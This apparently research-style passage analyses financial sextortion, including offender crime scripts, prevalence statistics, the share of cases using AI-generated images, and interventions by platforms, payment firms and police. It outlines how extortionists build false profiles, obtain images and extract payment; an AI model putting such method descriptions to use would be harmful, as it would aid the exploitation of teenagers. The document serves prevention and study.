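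In the United States, a bill reintroduced in May 2025 would expand the liability of providers that host, store or promote CSAM, with fines of up to $1 million per incident, or $5 million if a child is harmed. The EU's ban on AI systems that make CSAM has only just begun to apply, so it is too early to judge the effect of either measure.

Liability is most likely to work against companies that sell a service. A companion-chatbot operator whose product generates illegal images has customers, servers and usually an advertising account, and a large fine could make the business unprofitable. Online services already deter some offenders by keeping records, as the forum bans suggest, but those offenders turned to open models instead, and a fine would not remove the copies they had downloaded. Liability could still make developers more careful about which open models they release in future, though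 it might also lead some to publish anonymously or from a country without such a law.

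## Financial sextortion and the use of generated images

Financial sextortion is demanding money under threat of releasing sexual images. Extortionists used to need a real image, usually one the victim had sent them. Nudify services can remove that need. Police case files suggest that most extortionists still get a real image from the victim, but police and child-protection groups have repeatedly warned that extortionists will use generated images on a large scale.

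### Money and sexual control

*Minor-focused sextortion by adult strangers* (O'Malley, Holt and colleagues, 2023) presents a crime script based on 130 cases, drawn from news reports and court documents, in which adults coerced children they did not know. The offenders prepared, made contact, worked to gain the child's compliance, committed the offence and got away, much as in Cornish's universal script. Such offenders typically demand that the child produce CSAM, abuse another child or meet them in person.

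Financial sextortionists demand money, usually from boys or men they will never meet. *Online sextortion* (Edwards and Hollely, 2023) analysed 23,705 anonymous reports that victims had sent to a support forum since 2013. More than 19,000 described demands for money, and only 25 described sexual motives. The forum mainly helps fraud victims, so it probably attracts more financial cases.

A general survey is a better guide to how far the two offences overlap. In *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents*, Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,953 people aged 16 to 18 in mid-2024. Of these, 220 (11.3 percent) had experienced sextortion. About half of the victims had faced a demand for money, but only 9.6 percent had faced demands for both money and further intimate images. Young women were about as likely to be victims as young men, whereas almost all the victims in police files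 on financial sextortion are male.

An offender who wants more images may control a child for months, which gives a parent or a platform time to notice. A financial extortionist usually makes his threat within the hour, which leaves much less time for prevention.

### From a false profile to repeat demands

The best recent evidence on the financial offence comes from Scandinavian police. Norway's National Criminal Investigation Service (NCIS) identified 1,891 victims between January 2023 and October 2024 for its report *Financially motivated sexual extortion*. In Denmark, Rasmussen and Poulsen (2026), in *Seksuel afpresning på digitale platforme*, worked with the national police and coded by hand 334 cases from December 2025 to February 2026. Most were victims' reports to the police, and a few were notifications from NCMEC, the American hotline.

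| Step | What the offender does | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| False profile | Poses as a young woman | 88% of the names whose gender was recognizable were female (Edwards and Hollely) |
| Contact | Writes to the victim first | 81% of reports that answered the question (Edwards and Hollely) |
| Image | Persuades the victim to send pictures or undress on a video call | 59% in a chat, 22% on a call (Rasmussen and Poulsen) |
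| Threat | Threatens to send the image to people the victim knows | 45 minutes after first contact, on average (NCIS) |
| Payment | Demands money quickly | 30% of victims paid, half of them 3,000 kroner (about €400) or less (Rasmussen and Poulsen) |
| Repeat demands | Asks for more once the victim has paid | Often, though without a published percentage (NCIS) |

The first steps resemble those of "eWhoring" fraud, and some eWhoring tutorials suggested blackmail. Because of the last step, the total loss can greatly exceed the first demand. Offenders in the Philippines often charge a victim once for not releasing the images and again for deleting them. NCIS found that offenders had kept some victims under their control for more than a year.

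The median first demand in the forum reports was $700, so the offence depends on reaching many people. The harm to each victim can go far beyond losing money. NCIS cites an American review of 13,000 reports from October 2021 to March 2023, which found more than 20 suicides among the victims.

### How the groups are organized

NCIS traced 30 percent of the Norwegian cases to the Philippines, 16 percent to Nigeria and 8 percent to the Ivory Coast, and could not trace about 40 percent. Danish police, in NSK's *Sextortion med økonomisk motiv* (2026), name the same three countries, although they could link an offender to a country in only 43 percent of the cases they reviewed. In the forum reports, 48 percent of the payment addresses were in the Philippines. These addresses are weaker evidence of the extortionists' locations because they may belong to intermediaries.

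According to NCIS, sextortion offenders in Nigeria and the Ivory Coast tend to work alone to supplement their income, while Filipino offenders more often belong to organized groups that live off extortion. One offender or group in the Philippines had extorted 139 Norwegians, about 7 percent of all the victims NCIS identified.

Rasmussen and Poulsen cite a BBC report from a poor district of Lagos, where offenders worked in call-centre-like conditions and shared false profiles, prepared texts and victims' contact details. They also cite accounts of scam centres in parts of Asia that lure workers with false job advertisements and force them to defraud people online. Some people who send sextortion threats may therefore be victims of trafficking.

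Even offenders who work alone rely on others for instructions. NCIS found that people sell and share guides online and pass the method on to friends. WeProtect Global Alliance's *A web of deceit* (2024) cites research that found the most popular scripts had been public since 2021, and that TikTok, Instagram and YouTube had not blocked them. This is a neglected opportunity to intervene. Unlike a newly generated image, reused wording is recognizable to platforms in the messages they can read, but not on end-to-end encrypted services, where many of these conversations end up.

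Some groups also use money handlers. Offenders in the Ivory Coast have forced Norwegian victims to receive payments from other victims and send the money abroad. Police can find a handler in their own country much more easily than an extortionist overseas, but the handler may also be a victim. WeProtect Global Alliance cites an American indictment in which prosecutors allege that one Nigerian's operation took $2.5 million in Bitcoin.

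### What the yearly totals count

NCMEC (2026) received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025. Its figures for earlier years show a rise, as do those of the Danish police.

| Year | Reports to NCMEC | Reports to Danish police |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | not tracked | 450 |
| 2022 | 10,731 | 613 |
| 2023 | 26,718 | 1,209 |
| 2024 | more than 36,000 | 1,538 |
| 2025 | more than 50,000 | 1,842 |

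Growth slowed in Denmark, from 97 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2025. The American total grew by about 35 percent in 2024 and 39 percent in 2025, but a change in the law makes that trend hard to interpret. The REPORT Act, signed in May 2024, required American companies to report the online enticement of children, a category in which NCMEC includes sextortion. Reporting enticement had previously been voluntary. Most of NCMEC's sextortion reports come from companies, and 2025 was the first full year under the new duty, so some of the increase from 2024 to 2025 may reflect the law rather than more offending.

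Another change tends to lower the number of reports. NCMEC has observed offenders moving conversations more quickly to encrypted apps, some of which report little or nothing. Reports from children and parents would be more consistent over time, since the law did not change their obligations.

A single count can be misleading. Reports to the support forum fell from more than 400 a month in 2016 to about 20 a month in 2023, a year in which NCMEC's total more than doubled. Edwards and Hollely think victims had probably found other places to report. Police totals also depend on how many victims come forward, as in South Korea. Of several hundred Norwegian victims whom NCIS identified through sources other than police records, only about 5 percent had reported the crime.

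### How many cases involve a generated image

NCMEC's yearly totals do not separate generated images from real ones. Four other sources give some idea of the share of generated images, but they define it differently.

| Source | Cases | What the figure includes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCIS | 1,891 Norwegian victims, 2023–24 | Every case in which the victim had not sent a genuine image, including hacking | Under 10% |
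| Rasmussen and Poulsen | 334 Danish cases, winter 2025–26 | The victim had sent nothing, and the image showed someone else or came from AI | 7% |
| Wolbers and colleagues | 220 Australian victims aged 16 to 18, mid-2024 | The victim said the material was digitally manipulated | 41.4% |
| WeProtect Global Alliance | Cases involving children known by June 2024 | Offenders used generative AI apps | "A small number" |

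The Danish figure is the most useful because it is recent and limited to financial cases. It represents about 23 cases, and fewer of these must have involved AI-generated images, since the category also includes pictures of other people. Some victims may also have been too ashamed to admit that they had sent an image. But the files did not show how the offender got the image in 34 cases. If all of those had involved manipulated images, which is very unlikely, the share would be 17 percent.

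The Australian figure is much higher, partly because it covers every kind of sextortion, including threats from people the victim knew. "Digitally manipulated" could also mean cropped, captioned or crudely edited. And 71 percent of the victims said their most recent experience was more than a year before the survey, when convincing generated images were harder to make.

The police figures may still understate the share of all threats that use generated images. A teenager who receives an obvious fake may block the sender and never tell the police, but would report it in an anonymous survey. Another result from the Australian survey supports this. Among teenagers who had never shared intimate material, 6.1 percent had experienced sextortion, compared with 25.1 percent of those who had. These rates imply that roughly 85 of the 220 victims had never shared any. Offenders may have secretly filmed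 some of them, stolen their pictures or bluffed, but a substantial number of the threats could have used fakes. Generated images therefore probably appear in well under a tenth of the financial cases that reach the police, and perhaps in a larger share of the threats that teenagers receive.

One in five teenagers in Thorn's American survey *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025) had experienced sextortion. This figure combines threats involving real images of the teenager with threats involving images that people might believe were of them, so it does not show how often generated images were used.

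### Documented cases and warnings

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* confirms that strangers have used generated images in sextortion. In Axios' *AI's darkest turn*, Fallon McNulty, who works on child exploitation at NCMEC, described how offenders make a sexual image from a child's profile picture and send it to the child, who has never spoken to them or sent them a photograph.

WeProtect Global Alliance describes two reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline. In the first, a stranger sent a child fake explicit images and threatened to show them to the child's friends, and the child gave him debit card details. In the second, the offender wrote that he had used AI to make a video and demanded $850 in Bitcoin. The second report is weaker evidence because the message resembles the bulk emails that Edwards and Hollely describe, whose senders have no image. It is evidence that offenders mention AI to frighten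 people, but not that this offender had made anything.

Other statements are forecasts or impressions. ThePrint's *AI-powered sextortion seeing a surge worldwide due to its 'effectiveness'* (2026) reports that Interpol expects sextortion to intensify and blames AI for making it worse. Rasmussen and Poulsen note that Danish police have described a marked rise in cases with fake intimate images, but without giving a number. Even if the rise is real, such cases could still make up a small share of the total if there were hardly any before.

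WeProtect Global Alliance suggested in 2024 that generated images might lead extortionists to target more girls, since they would no longer have to persuade victims to send anything. Any such shift is not yet visible in these police files, where men and boys made up 98 percent of the Norwegian victims in 2023–24 and 97 percent of the Danish victims in 2025.

### Why extortionists may not need generated images

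Most offenders already get a real image quickly, in a chat or on a video call, without spending money. They also learn from the conversation who the victim's friends are, where he studies or works and whether he seems likely to pay. An offender who skipped the conversation would have to find this out another way.

A real image probably also frightens the victim more. Someone who sent a picture knows that it is genuine and often blames himself, whereas someone who receives a fake can truthfully deny it. NCIS suggests that victims may feel less pressure to pay as synthetic images become common and people talk about them more openly. But knowing that an image is fake may not help a victim whose classmates or employer believe it. Offenders who use fakes rely on the fear that others will believe the images, and the child who sent the debit card details had found the pictures frighteningly realistic.

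Generated images attract offenders because most people refuse to send a real one. WeProtect Global Alliance cites research commissioned by Snapchat in six countries, in which 31 percent of the teenagers approached by an extortionist eventually shared a compromising picture. Offenders could use generated images against the other 69 percent, and those who automate the work might profit even if few victims pay. Nobody has published the share of these victims who pay. The Danish files record both how the offender obtained the image and whether the victim paid, but about 23 cases are too few to compare payment rates reliably. Danish and Norwegian police could make a better comparison by combining their files.

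Offenders may have adopted generative AI faster for chatting with victims than for making images. Offenders in the Ivory Coast pose as girls local to their victims and write in Norwegian or Danish that looks machine-translated. NCIS expects AI to improve the false profiles and the chat as well, which would lead victims to send more real images and reduce the need for fake ones.

### Removing accounts and protecting teenagers

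In July 2024 Meta announced that it had removed about 63,000 Instagram accounts in Nigeria that had attempted financial sextortion. A network of around 20 people ran about 2,500 of them, or about 125 per person, so accounts are evidently easy to replace. Meta said that most of the attempts had failed and most had targeted adults.

The number of removed accounts does not show how the removals affected victims. In the 2025 cases that Danish police reviewed, Instagram was still the second most common place of first contact, at 16 percent, just behind Facebook. Offenders therefore kept using Instagram, but this figure does not show whether they used it less than before. Meta could publish the number of users who reported such threats each week before and after the removals. Researchers could then compare Nigerian offenders, whose accounts Meta removed, with Filipino offenders.

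Other measures try to keep strangers away from teenagers. In February 2024 Apple and Google removed a social app from their stores because extortionists were using it, but no one appears to have measured whether its users received fewer threats or met the same offenders elsewhere. In September 2024 Meta began moving teenagers on Instagram to accounts that are private by default, which hides their lists of friends from strangers. Edwards and Hollely had argued that access to those lists makes the threat credible.

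The Australian survey gives some support to this approach. Sextortion had affected 10.4 percent of teenagers who usually kept their accounts private and 15.2 percent of those who kept them public. This difference may overstate the benefit of private accounts if cautious teenagers choose them and also avoid sending pictures, or understate it if some victims made their accounts private after the threat. Because Meta introduced the new accounts in some countries months before others, researchers could compare reports from teenagers in the two groups of countries during those months.

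### Payment services and gift cards

Payment looked like a chokepoint ten years ago. Western Union handled 74 percent of the payments in the forum reports overall, but only 26 percent of those since the start of 2022, the same share as PayPal. Edwards and Hollely did not link this change to any particular control, and victims may simply have become used to newer services.

Offenders told Norwegian victims to use more than 20 payment methods. If one payment failed, the offender often suggested another method, and several victims used three or more. Some payment companies had introduced special checks on transfers to Nigeria, but NCIS reports that offenders found ways around them. Unlike sellers of counterfeit software, who needed a bank that would accept card payments, an extortionist can use whatever account the victim already has.

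Gift cards may offer a better opportunity. They made up 31 percent of the payment methods that offenders proposed in the Danish cases, compared with 48 percent for money-transfer companies and 19 percent for cryptocurrency. Three online retailers accounted for about seven in ten of the gift-card mentions, so action by a few companies could affect much of this trade. NCIS notes that gift cards leave few traces, which is why police know little about the trade.

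Offenders hurry their victims, and in at least 145 of the 334 Danish cases they insisted on constant, rapid replies. A short delay on a first transfer to a stranger, or a warning that described the scam, might give a victim time to talk to someone without permanently blocking the payment. No published study appears to have tested this for sextortion. Companies could test the warning by showing it to a random half of the customers making such transfers and comparing how many in each half went ahead.

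### Arrests and extraditions

Interpol's Operation Contender 3.0 led to 260 arrests for romance fraud and sextortion in 14 African countries in 2025. The FBI worked with Nigerian police on a case in 2023, and American authorities announced the extradition of a Nigerian in February 2026, according to George Herald's *Sextortion scams surge worldwide as teenage boys remain primary targets* (2026).

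An individual offender still runs little risk. According to Rasmussen and Poulsen, Danish police have dropped 79 percent of the sextortion reports received since 2019, often because the offenders were in countries that cooperate little with them. Arresting a lone offender would also prevent far fewer offences than arresting a group like the one that extorted 139 Norwegians.

Reports to Danish police rose by 20 percent in the year of the Interpol operation, but they might have risen faster without it. The operation covered only African countries, so cases linked to the Philippines could serve as a comparison. If the arrests reduced sextortion, cases linked to Nigeria and the Ivory Coast should have fallen relative to those in the following months. The estimate would be imprecise because a large share of cases have no known country.

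### Advice not to pay

Police and hotlines advise victims not to pay, or at least to get help before deciding. NCMEC warns that paying rarely stops the blackmail. The Norwegian figures provide a rough check on whether paying protects the victim.

NCIS knows that offenders shared the images in at least 11 percent of cases. In those cases, about 30 percent of victims had paid and 45 percent had not, with the rest unknown. About half of adult victims and a fifth of children paid, which works out at roughly 45 percent of all victims. If paying had no effect, the ratio of payers to non-payers should be the same among victims whose images were shared as among all victims. Dividing one ratio by the other gives

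(30 ÷ 45) ÷ (45 ÷ 55) ≈ 0.8.

Victims who paid were about 80 percent as likely as the others to have their images shared. With only about 150 usable cases, this difference could be due to chance, and in 85 percent of all cases the police do not know whether the images were shared. Still, the calculation shows no sign that paying gives victims the strong protection they hope for.

Refusing to pay does not guarantee that a victim's images won't be distributed, and advice that promises this is misleading. WeProtect Global Alliance cites a finding that 70 percent of victims who ignored the demands did not have their images distributed, which suggests that up to 30 percent did. The stronger argument against paying is that it often leads to further demands.

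It is unclear whether the advice has changed what victims do. A smaller share of victims paid in the recent Danish cases (30 percent) than in the earlier Norwegian ones, but the Danish files include more children, who pay less often, and payment status was unknown in 9 percent of cases. Police could learn more by asking victims who report threats whether they had heard the advice beforehand, but this would miss the people it helped most, who blocked the offender and never contacted the police.
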